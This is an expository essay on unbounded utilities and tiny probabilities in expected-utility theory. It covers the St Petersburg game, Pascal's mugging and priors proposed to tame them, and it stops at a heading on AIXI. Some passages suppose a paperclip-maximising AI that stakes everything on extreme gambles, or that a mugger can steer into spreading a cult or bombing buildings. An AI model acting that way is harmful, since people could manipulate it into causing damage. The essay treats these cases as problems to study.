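# Unbounded payoffs and tiny probabilities in expected-utility theory

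## Expected utility and the St Petersburg game

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use it to describe decisions and to work out how a rational agent should make them. The theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds the results, and ranks options by their totals. This works well when utilities have fixed upper and lower limits. Without those limits, the total can be infinite or undefined, and even a finite total can depend almost entirely on a very unlikely outcome. Mathematicians encountered this difficulty in 1713 in a problem about a dice game, and researchers have been proposing solutions ever since.

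An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A prospect is an option described as a probability distribution over outcomes. Value is the quantity the agent cares about, such as lives saved or objects made, before any attitude to risk is taken into account. Utility is the number whose probability-weighted average the agent maximises. It may equal value or be a curved function of it.

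Suppose a coastguard can send a boat, which will certainly save 4 people, or a helicopter, which has an even chance of saving 10 and otherwise saves nobody. If value is the number of lives saved, the helicopter's expected value is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 and the boat's is 4, so a coastguard whose utility equals the number of lives saved sends the helicopter. A colleague also thinks that saving more lives is better and differs only in her attitude to risk. Her utility is the square root of the number saved, which gives 1/2 × √10, or about 1.58, for the helicopter and √4 = 2 for the boat, so she sends the boat. She values the helicopter exactly as much as saving 2.5 lives for certain, since √2.5 is also about 1.58, and those 2.5 lives are called the helicopter's certainty equivalent for her.

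### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual reason for ranking prospects by an average is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between prospects and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
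- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

An agent who meets these conditions ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity also lets us measure utility. We can give some outcome C a utility of 0 and a better outcome A a utility of 1. For an outcome D that is better still, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery that yields D with probability p and C otherwise. Then p times the utility of D equals 1, so D has utility 1/p. If p is one in a million, for example, D has a utility of a million. Utility is unbounded above when there are outcomes with arbitrarily small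 p.

In its usual form, the theorem covers prospects with finitely many outcomes. The expectation is then a finite sum of finite numbers, so it always exists, however high the utilities go. An agent whose utility is the number of lives saved, with no ceiling, satisfies all four conditions. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains an argument that continuity forces utility to be bounded, but the argument rules out only an outcome of infinite utility. If a prize were infinitely good, any positive chance of it would beat a sure 2 dollars, so no lottery between that prize and 1 dollar could be exactly as good as 2 dollars. Utility can be finite for every outcome and still have no upper bound. Problems arise with prospects that have infinitely many outcomes, and the St Petersburg game is the oldest of these.

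### The game and Bernoulli's remedy

Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player receives 2^k dollars: 2 dollars for heads on the first toss, 4 for heads on the second, 8 on the third. The probability that the first heads comes on toss k is 1/2^k, so the expected payoff is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

After N terms the sum is N, so it eventually passes every finite number. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore pay any finite price for a single game. Yet half of all games pay 2 dollars, three quarters pay no more than 4, and only one in 512 pays more than 1,000.

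The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Neugebauer recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Bernoulli paired it with a problem in which the prize grows by one coin with each roll instead of doubling. This companion game has no largest prize either, but its expectation is exactly six coins. A game with an unlimited prize can therefore have a finite expectation if the probabilities shrink fast enough. Montmort replied that the problems were easy and required only summing the series, but he did not sum them himself. In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his own treatment in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy at St Petersburg, and the game is named after that city.

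In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954, English translation), Daniel Bernoulli argued that a gamble's worth depends on the utility of the money to the person who holds it. A poor man with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing may be wise to sell that chance for 9,000, while a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. To make this exact, Bernoulli assumed that a small gain in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth already there. If x is wealth and y is utility, then dy = b dx/x for some constant b, so utility is a logarithmic function of wealth.

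Take utility to be the natural logarithm of the prize, leaving aside the player's other wealth. The prize 2^k then has utility k ln 2, and the expected utility of the game is

ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …)

The series in brackets adds up to 2, because it can be split into 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … and so on, which add up to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Expected utility is therefore 2 ln 2, about 1.39, and the certainty equivalent is 4 dollars, since ln 4 = 2 ln 2. Bernoulli's own prizes were half as large, starting at 1 ducat, and he took the logarithm of the player's whole fortune. He valued his game at 2 ducats for a man with nothing, about 3 for a man with 10 ducats, about 4 for one with 100 and about 6 for one with 1,000.

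Cramer had reached nearly the same idea ten years earlier, as Bernoulli acknowledged. Cramer calculated that the same game is worth 13 ducats if sums above 2^24 ducats bring no further satisfaction, and about 2.9 ducats if satisfaction is proportional to the square root of money.

### Menger's reply

In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed that logarithmic utility makes the game's expected utility finite for Bernoulli's prizes, but not for prizes that grow fast enough. Let the prize for heads on toss k be e^(2^k) dollars. Its logarithm is 2^k, its contribution to expected utility is 1/2^k × 2^k = 1, and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The first five prizes are about 7 dollars, 55 dollars, 2,981 dollars, 9 million dollars and 79 trillion dollars. The same construction gives an infinite expected utility for any utility function without an upper bound, because for each k there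 is a prize whose utility is at least 2^k. Menger concluded that utility has to be bounded, and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that he thought this was the only solution.

The physicist Ole Peters disputes that conclusion in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010). He points out that Menger tied the prizes to the player's wealth w, so that heads on toss k pays w × e^(2^k) − w. Even the smallest prize is then more than six times the player's wealth. Any ticket she can afford therefore guarantees a profit, and it is not absurd to pay a great deal for it.

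That is a fair complaint about Menger's schedule of prizes, but it can be met by setting the first thirty prizes to zero and keeping the rest. If heads comes up within thirty tosses, the player has her wealth minus the ticket price, which has a finite logarithm as long as it is more than zero. The later terms in her expected utility still add up to infinity, so a player with logarithmic utility would pay any price short of her entire fortune for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting anything back.

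### What people pay

A casino cannot honestly offer the full game, so experimenters have mostly offered shortened ones. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered thirty people at the University of Magdeburg nine versions to play with their own money. Version N allowed at most N tosses, paid 2^k euros if the first heads came on toss k, and paid nothing if heads never came. Its expected payoff was N euros and its price was 25 cents less, so anyone maximising expected money would have accepted all nine. The experimenters drew one of each participant's decisions at random and carried it out. For the one-toss and two-toss versions, 87% accepted. The share fell to 63% at four tosses, 43% at six and 17% at nine, where the ticket cost 8.75 euros and lost money about seven times in eight. Of the thirty, 26 turned down at least one bet.

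Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, asked for bids on the uncapped game, with prizes starting at 1 dollar. They gave twenty Duke University students 5 or 10 dollars a week beforehand, so that the money would feel like the students' own. Each student named a maximum price, and the experimenters then drew a random price. Students who had bid more than the random price paid that price and played, so students had no reason to understate their bids. The median bid was 1.75 dollars. Among 220 people who answered a hypothetical version, the median was 1.50 dollars.

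Under Bernoulli's rule, the same game is worth about 6 dollars to someone who owns 1,000, so falling marginal utility of wealth does not by itself explain bids this low. Doubt about the casino's funds is not enough to explain them either. Hayden and Platt capped the hypothetical game at top prizes from 8 to 32,768 dollars, which moves the expected payoff from 2.50 to 8.50, and the typical bid stayed between 1.50 and 2. They propose that people bid roughly the median payoff. Neugebauer instead infers that participants disregarded outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less, because every version that allowed more than six tosses drew the same bids in his experiments.

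The samples are small and the stakes are low, and both readings fit most of the figures. On either reading, people turn down games whose expected payoff is finite and ordinary. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence about infinite sums, and it leaves open whether a rational agent should share it.

### Remedies that depend on money

The real game has a small expected value because the casino's funds are limited. If the bank can pay at most 2^N dollars, the first N terms contribute 1 dollar each and all the longer runs together contribute one more, for a total of N + 1. Cox and colleagues calculate that the game is worth 26 dollars if the bank can pay up to 2^25 dollars, about 33.6 million. Doubling the bank's funds adds only one dollar to that value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the original game is a liar, since no bank can cover unlimited payoffs.

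But the limit keeps the expectation finite only if the player is certain of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson observed that any positive probability that the offer is honest and unlimited makes the expectation infinite again, since a small fraction of infinity is still infinite. The prizes also need not be money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested that they could be experiences of a kind the player has never had.

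Peters's own solution does not use utility. He rejects averaging over the possible outcomes of one game, because a gambler lives through only one history and cannot draw on what she would have won in the others. He instead calculates how fast her wealth would grow if she played such games repeatedly. A player with wealth w who pays c for a ticket and wins m multiplies her wealth by r = (w − c + m)/w. Over T rounds these factors multiply, so her growth rate per round is the logarithm of their product divided by T, which is the average of ln r. Over a long run, this average converges to the probability-weighted sum of ln r. The sum equals the expected change in logarithmic utility, but Peters derives it from the way wealth compounds. A player should buy the ticket when the sum is positive.

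*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives an example of how much depends on whether gains and losses compound. A player starts with 1 dollar and tosses a coin that either raises it to 1.50 or lowers it to 0.60, for an expected result of 1.05. If each round adds 50 cents or subtracts 40, she gains 5 cents a round on average and should keep playing. If each round instead multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, a typical pair of rounds, with one win and one loss, multiplies it by 0.9, and in the long run her wealth almost certainly shrinks. She should therefore judge the gamble by the expected change in her wealth when changes add, and by the expected logarithm of her wealth when they multiply.

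### Lives and paperclips

Many agents care about something that does not behave like wealth. A public health agency may count lives saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a common example in writing on AI safety, an artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its designers set utility equal to value, which for this agent is the number of paperclips, a St Petersburg game with prizes in paperclips has infinite expected utility, and none of the monetary remedies removes the infinity.

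The marginal value of wealth falls because a person buys what she needs most first. This reason does not apply to counts of lives or paperclips. The millionth person saved is worth no less than the first, and under the paperclip agent's goal the millionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. Logarithmic utility would make going from one life saved to two as great an improvement as going from one million to two million. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone with all the money she can use may still want more planets full of happy people, the more the better. An agent may still have a curved utility function over lives, as the second coastguard did, but the curve must be justified by an attitude to risk, and Menger's construction applies to it if it is unbounded.

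A casino's funds don't limit the payoffs, either. Matter, energy and time limit the number of paperclips, but an agent still has an infinite expectation if it assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to an unlimited game under a physics without those limits.

Lives saved in successive emergencies add up rather than compound. Under additive dynamics, Peters and Gell-Mann's method gives the ordinary expected change, which is infinite for the St Petersburg game. They also say that their methods offer little insight into a gamble that someone faces only once, and a decision that fixes the whole future supply of paperclips is such a gamble. If an agent's factories build more factories, its resources do compound, but its goal is still the final number of paperclips, not the logarithm of that number. If it staked all its factories on each of a hundred tosses of Peters and Gell-Mann's coin, the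 expected number of factories would rise about 131-fold, while the median would fall to about half a percent of the starting number. If the final number of paperclips is proportional to the final number of factories, an agent that maximises expected paperclips takes the bet.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Discussions of the paradox often confuse three problems. The first is an outcome that is infinitely good or bad, such as the eternal happiness in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of heaven justifies a religious life. Such outcomes break the continuity condition and need a theory of infinite value. The St Petersburg game has no such outcomes, since every run that ends in heads pays a finite prize. The other two problems arise even if every outcome is finite, and they are the ones addressed by bounding utility, ignoring small probabilities or changing the method of averaging.

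Unbounded payoffs can make a gamble's expectation infinite or undefined. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expectation, so expected-utility theory ranks it above every prize it offers. An expectation can be undefined only if the gamble has losses as well as gains. Hájek and the philosopher Harris Nover introduced such a gamble, the Pasadena game, in 2004. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss k, the player wins 2^k/k when k is odd and loses that amount when k is even. The terms of the expectation are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which add up to ln 2 in that order and to half of ln 2 in another, and nothing in the description of the game favours either order.

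In the other failure, the expectation is finite but depends on a tiny probability. A St Petersburg game that stops after 100 tosses, and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then, has an expectation of exactly 100. Half of that comes from prizes beyond the fiftieth toss, which a player has less than one chance in a quadrillion of winning. A paperclip agent that must choose between this game and 60 paperclips for certain will play, but it would take the 60 if those fifty prizes were removed. A single outcome can have the same effect if it is large enough. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises such an outcome in return for a small payment.

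## Pascal's mugging and priors that shrink as the stakes grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, introduced the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people (a finite number far too large to write out in digits). He is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to a larger world outside it. His story is almost certainly false. But suppose an agent counts every death equally, without limit, and would pay five dollars to prevent one. It will then pay the stranger if it thinks there is even a 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 chance that paying saves those people.

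In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal gives that a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times as much, Pascal lowers his probability because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

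The mugger then offers happy days instead of money. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can supply any finite number of them. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he would break even on a promise of 10^16 extra days. The mugger promises 10^18, which gives Pascal an expected net gain of 99 days. Pascal counts every happy day equally and is not averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

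Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to assign the same probability to the mugger keeping his promise, however large the promise is. Earlier, when the two were bargaining over livres, he lowered his probability as the promised sum grew. Several proposed repairs amount to continuing to lower the probability as the promised payoff grows.

### Short names for vast numbers

Most people accept that extravagant stories deserve less belief. One way to make this exact is a complexity penalty, which sets an agent's prior (the probability it gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence) at 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies the hypothesis. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million. The stranger's story takes many more bits, because the program has to specify the outer universe, its laws and the stranger's motives.

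*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) shows where this penalty works and where it fails. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googol (10^100) lives. A penalty of 332 bits is a factor of roughly 10^-100, so if the story takes more than 332 bits to specify, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. If he promises to save a googolplex (10^googol) lives instead, the story would have to take about 3.3 googol bits to offset the larger payoff, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a program that computes a googolplex is only slightly longer than one that computes a googol, so the penalty barely grows.

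Arrow notation can express even larger numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. If each extra arrow adds ten bits to the program, the prior falls by a factor of 1,024 at each step, while the stake grows from 27 to 7.6 trillion and then to a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

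Bostrom's stake of 10^18 days is small by this standard. Yudkowsky says he would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random stranger having such powers. He also says a stake needs at least two exponentiations to outweigh the complexity penalty.

The agent can have this problem without meeting a mugger. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), the mugger points out that anyone can imagine that the next person they talk to is secretly making such an offer. Any action has some remote chance of affecting 3↑↑↑3 people, and a more remote chance of affecting 3↑↑↑↑3. Peter de Blanc proved a general theorem about the resulting sums. A person would dismiss this reasoning, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates the probabilities and acts on whatever total it gets.

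### A standard offer and a standard threat

Two examples with smaller numbers are easier to reason about. In the standard offer, a stranger asks for 5 units of value in return for a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units. If utility equals value, the expected gain from paying is 10^-10 × 10^15 − 5, or about 100,000 units. In the standard threat, he asks for 5 units, and refusing carries a 10^-10 chance of losing 10^15. Paying removes that risk, so paying has an expected value of −5 and refusing has an expected value of −100,000. An agent that maximises expected value pays in both cases, whether the units are lives, happy days or paperclips.

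In both examples, 10^-10 is the agent's probability after it has weighed all its evidence, including the stranger's manner. To refuse the offer, it would need a probability below 5 × 10^-15, which is 20,000 times smaller. Anyone who wants to solve the problem by changing the agent's prior has to explain why a reasonable agent would end up with a probability that low.

An agent that pays once will pay again, so if it starts with 1,000 units, 200 such demands leave it with nothing. If the 200 chances are independent, the probability that at least one pays out is about 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern Branwen compares this to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. It isn't strictly one, because the agent has that small chance of ending up with 10^15 units, and by its own calculation each payment was worth making.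 The practical danger is that anyone who knows how the agent decides can control it. Branwen notes that the mugger could also ask it to spread his new cult or help him bomb buildings.

Experience gives the agent little protection. The agent may trust a stranger less after he breaks a promise, but he can raise the stake to make up for it. He can also set the date of payment after the agent's death, or send a colleague next time. If the agent gets a reputation for giving in to threats, other people have a reason to threaten it too.

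### How fast the probability has to fall

Let p(U) be the probability that the stranger keeps a promise of U units. The offer is worth p(U) × U. If p(U) never drops below some positive floor, or falls more slowly than 1/U, he can always find a promise large enough to justify giving him what he asks for. If p(U) equals c/U for some constant c, every promise is worth c, so a bigger promise gains him nothing. If p(U) falls faster than 1/U, the value of the offer shrinks towards zero as the promise grows, so a single offer can no longer dominate the agent's choice.

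Even if the probability p(U) of a payoff U falls faster than 1/U, so that the products p(U) × U shrink to zero, the expectation can still be infinite. For example, suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the St Petersburg game, and the prize 2^k has a probability proportional to 1/(k × 2^k). The contributions to the expectation are then proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the probabilities are instead proportional to 1/(k² × 2^k), the contributions are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These numbers shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, about 1.64, so the expectation is finite.

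Branwen argues for a probability that falls exactly as fast as 1/U. His reason is that a mugger who wants 20 dollars could ask for a penny 2,000 times instead, promising a proportionally smaller reward each time. If the probability falls faster than 1/U, the agent may accept all the small deals and refuse the large one, even though the total price and the total reward are the same.

But a probability of c/U has the same defect. Each penny deal has an expected value of c, and so does the 20-dollar deal. If c is worth one dollar to the agent, it refuses to pay 20 dollars once but agrees to pay a penny 2,000 times. In Yudkowsky's joking example, a man who gives the mugger odds of exactly 1/U refuses to pay five dollars for U lives, then haggles and buys U/500 lives for a penny. The agent can avoid the inconsistency by treating the stranger's honesty across all 2,000 deals as a single hypothesis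 and basing its probability on the total reward.

### The leverage penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's first post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested why the probability should fall in proportion to 1/U. If one person's decision settles the fate of a million others, only about one in a million inhabitants of that world is in her position. Someone who doesn't yet know which inhabitant she is should therefore assign a probability of about one in a million to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky named this factor the leverage penalty. His own, looser version allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an outcome and up to ten such decisions to settle each person's fate, so the probability of deciding the fate of U people is at most 100/U.

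Hanson's argument is not about muggers, so it offers a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on the result people want. If the units in the standard offer are lives, a penalty of 1/U gives the promise of 10^15 lives a prior of 10^-15. The offer then has an expected value of one life, and the agent won't give up five lives for it.

The leverage penalty alone does not make the expectation finite. Yudkowsky imagines a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on without end. Each possibility contributes one life to the expectation, so the total is infinite. He therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by the complexity penalty. Multiplying by the stake then cancels the leverage penalty, so each hypothesis contributes only its complexity penalty, 2^-K. If no program is the beginning of another, these contributions add up to at most 1, so the expectation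 is finite.

#### Evidence that the agent cannot accept

Yudkowsky's title refers to the Muggles of the Harry Potter books, ordinary people who fail to notice magic. In his story, a woman refuses to pay a mugger five dollars to save a googolplex lives, because she thinks her chance of being able to help so many is about one in a googolplex. She still refuses after he tears a hole in the sky. To change her mind, he would need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he is not, which is about 3.3 googol bits of evidence. But her eyes supply only roughly a megabit a second after processing, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. The chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves by accident and faked the whole experience is also greater than one in a googolplex.

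A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. She rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today would be in a position to decide whether that many people ever exist. The penalty now distorts her beliefs about physics as well as her response to a mugger, since it leads her to reject a well-supported theory because too much good could come of it.

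Yudkowsky gives two partial answers. The first is that the penalty does no such harm when the stakes fit inside the observable universe. He supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more by looking around the room.

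His other answer is that evidence can change what the agent does even when it hardly changes what the agent believes. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. The probability that he can save U lives rises from 1/U to 10^9/U, so the agent pays him for an expected billion lives saved. The value of paying now depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, because the agent pays while almost certain that it will do no good. He says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for that kind of revision, and he admits that he hasn't specified it formally. In 2013 he still considered the combined penalty the best available candidate.

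The second answer also works against the penalty in ordinary cases. With a prior of 1/U, the standard offer is worth one life before the stranger speaks. If his words are only ten times more likely to come from an honest benefactor than from a liar, the offer is worth ten lives and the agent should pay 5 for it. The agent therefore needs the complexity penalty to refuse even this modest offer.

#### Stakes that are not people

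Hanson's argument depends on counting the people who might have been in the agent's place. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal himself receives all the happy days, so there is no large group of other people to count. Counting days of life instead of people would restore the penalty, but not for an agent whose goal is paperclips. A world with 10^15 extra paperclips needn't contain any extra agents, so the agent has no reason to find its own position surprising.

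Yudkowsky suggests counting every node in the network of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person. This would cover paperclips, but only if the agent reasons as though it might have been one. The agent has no clear reason to do so, since a paperclip cannot reason about which object it is. Branwen separately objects that if the universe contains infinitely many people, every one of them could be in a position to affect U others, and the position would not be rare.

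### Shrinking noisy estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, treats the mugger's figure as a very noisy measurement. People already discount such measurements when they choose a restaurant, and most would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate formalises this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

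For a charity or a mugger there are no reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses variances. Suppose that, judging by life experience, the value of an action follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

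(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(s² + 1)

An estimate of 10 becomes 9.9 if s is 0.1, 5 if s is 1, and about 0.1 if s is 10. For the mugging, Karnofsky assumes that the error s is as large as the estimate X, which makes the adjusted value X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 then becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, a claim of 100 about 0.01, and a claim of 10^15 about 10^-15. The adjusted value shrinks as the claim grows. Karnofsky thinks this is right because a threat to harm one person is more plausible than a threat to harm a hundred, and should carry more weight.

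This result depends heavily on how the error s grows with the claim X. If s stayed at 1,000 whatever the mugger said, the adjusted value would be X divided by about a million, and a claim of 10^15 would still be worth about a billion. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a mugger, who can easily add zeros to his promise, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

The conclusion also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, the probability density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 2 × 10^-22 times the density at the mean, and a value 10^15 standard deviations out is practically impossible. Karnofsky says the analysis extends to log-normal distributions if applied to the logarithms of the quantities. But a log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, so the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, and this can reverse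 the conclusion.

Suppose the natural logarithm of an action's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error in the logarithm of the estimate has standard deviation 3, so that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 20. For an estimate of 10^15 units, the logarithm is about 34.5. Dividing by 3² + 1 gives a posterior mean of 3.45, and the posterior variance is 0.9. The expected value of a log-normal quantity is the exponential of its logarithm's mean plus half the variance, which here is e^3.9, or about 50 units. An agent with this prior pays the 5 units. She can learn a good deal about the middle of the distribution from a lifetime of ordinary decisions but very little about its tail, so she can't tell from that experience which of the two priors she should use.

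Shrinkage is also meant for figures that leave out the prior. Bostrom's Pascal already accounts for his doubts when he gives the mugger a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the 10^-10 in the standard offer is also the agent's final probability. Adjusting either figure again would count the same scepticism twice. Karnofsky has to argue instead that Pascal's probability was too high to begin with.

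### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan ask what might happen if Pascal refuses. Their reply borrows from an old objection to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards belief there might be another who rewards disbelief. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a passer-by asks how likely it is that some other visitor will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote reward for paying and left out the equally remote rewards for refusing. If every remote reward on one side has a match on the other, they cancel out, and the only remaining difference is whether Pascal keeps his wallet.

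This reply does not require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger objects that any serious danger can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in this quadrillionth of a second, the mugger says, or in the next, and each chance is negligible. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal can lower all of those chances by stepping back. No comparable chances offset them, so they still count.

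Yudkowsky considered cancellation and rejected it because the probabilities would have to match almost perfectly. Suppose that paying in the standard offer brings a 10^-10 chance of the prize. For cancellation to work, the chance that refusing brings an equal prize must be less than 5 × 10^-15 lower, so the two probabilities must agree to within one part in 20,000. For 3↑↑↑3 lives, they would have to agree to more decimal places than anyone could write down. Even if the priors matched that closely, the mugger's words would make the probabilities unequal, because those words are not exactly equally likely under the two hypotheses.

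Hiller and Hasan reply that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to favour either side and so should treat them as equal. That would be a good answer if Pascal had no evidence. They also argue that the evidence he has counts against the mugger. A being with nearly unlimited power would hardly need to take a wallet in an alley, so the mugger's demand for one makes it less likely that he has such power.

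This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it doesn't restore the balance, and a tiny probability still determines Pascal's decision. Suppose that, on this reading, refusing raises the chance of the prize by 10^-11 compared with accepting. Refusing is then worth 10,000 units more, so he should turn the mugger away even if the mugger offers him 1,000 units in cash to take the deal.

### Choosing a prior for its conclusion

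An agent can also adopt a shrinking prior without any argument from crowds or noisy estimates, simply by assuming that its chance of affecting U units falls fast enough as U grows for its expectations to be finite. Philosophers call this reply dogmatic. They usually object that an agent should form beliefs by looking at the world and then decide what to do, whereas this agent picks its beliefs to avoid a decision it dislikes.

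Hiller and Hasan illustrate the complaint with a dialogue. Their Pascal says that the mugger's chance of delivering x days of bliss is 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day. He guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x, which makes the expected value of the whole encounter a few billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that if he promises x days, 2^x others like him are silently promising the same. The factors of 2^x cancel, and the terms of the sum become x/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)). These approach a millionth instead of zero, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite when Pascal divides it by 10^18 to reflect his disbelief in the boss.

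Pascal then replaces x with 2^x in his formula, which makes the total finite again. The mugger asks what reason Pascal has to use the new formula, other than wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no answer. He could refuse to name any probabilities, but then he would have to explain which other questions he may refuse to answer, and why.

Pascal gives up too early here. He wrote his first formula for the days that one mugger promises. If he had applied it to the total on offer, x × 2^x days, the deal would still have been worth less than a millionth of a day. He would not have needed a second formula, though he would still have had to defend the first.

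The laws of probability partly support him. The probabilities of different payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the probability of receiving exactly U units cannot stay above 1/U for every large U. But it can stay above 1/U for selected values. In the St Petersburg game, the prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of exactly 1/U. A complexity penalty assigns payoffs such as 3↑↑↑3 probabilities far above 1/U because these numbers have short descriptions, and a mugger would name numbers of this kind.

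A simple argument also supports a floor on the probability that the mugger keeps his promise. Suppose Pascal gives some positive probability q to the hypothesis that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount he promises. If the size of the promise is not itself evidence, the chance that he keeps any promise is at least q. Pascal can avoid this floor by setting q to zero, but then no evidence could ever persuade him that the mugger has this power. He can also treat a larger promise as stronger evidence of lying, which is sensible up to a point, since liars can promise anything. But for the expected value of every offer to stay below a fixed amount, the evidence of lying has to grow at least in proportion to the promise, and nothing we know about liars guarantees that it does.

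Defenders of dogmatic priors compare them to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. No one can justify that preference from experience without already relying on it, but people adopt it because they could not learn anything without some such assumption. The defenders argue that an agent with unbounded utility likewise needs a shrinking prior to act.

A prior that shrinks with utility is less like Occam's razor than it looks, because it depends on what the agent wants and Occam's razor does not. Suppose two agents have the same evidence about physics, but one values only paperclips and the other only staples. Each has to doubt any theory that would let it make vast numbers of the thing it values, so they disagree about physics because they have different goals. Hanson's penalty avoids this by counting people, whatever the agent values. For the same reason, it does not stop a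 mugger who offers paperclips.

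## Agents that give every computable world some probability

A mugger can exploit an agent only if the agent gives his story some positive probability. One influential theory of learning makes this unavoidable by having the agent start with a positive probability for every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so that evidence can eventually confirm any of them. Peter de Blanc proved that if such an agent's utility is unbounded, then generally no policy it could follow has a finite expected utility, even when no mugger is present.

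### The universal prior and AIXI

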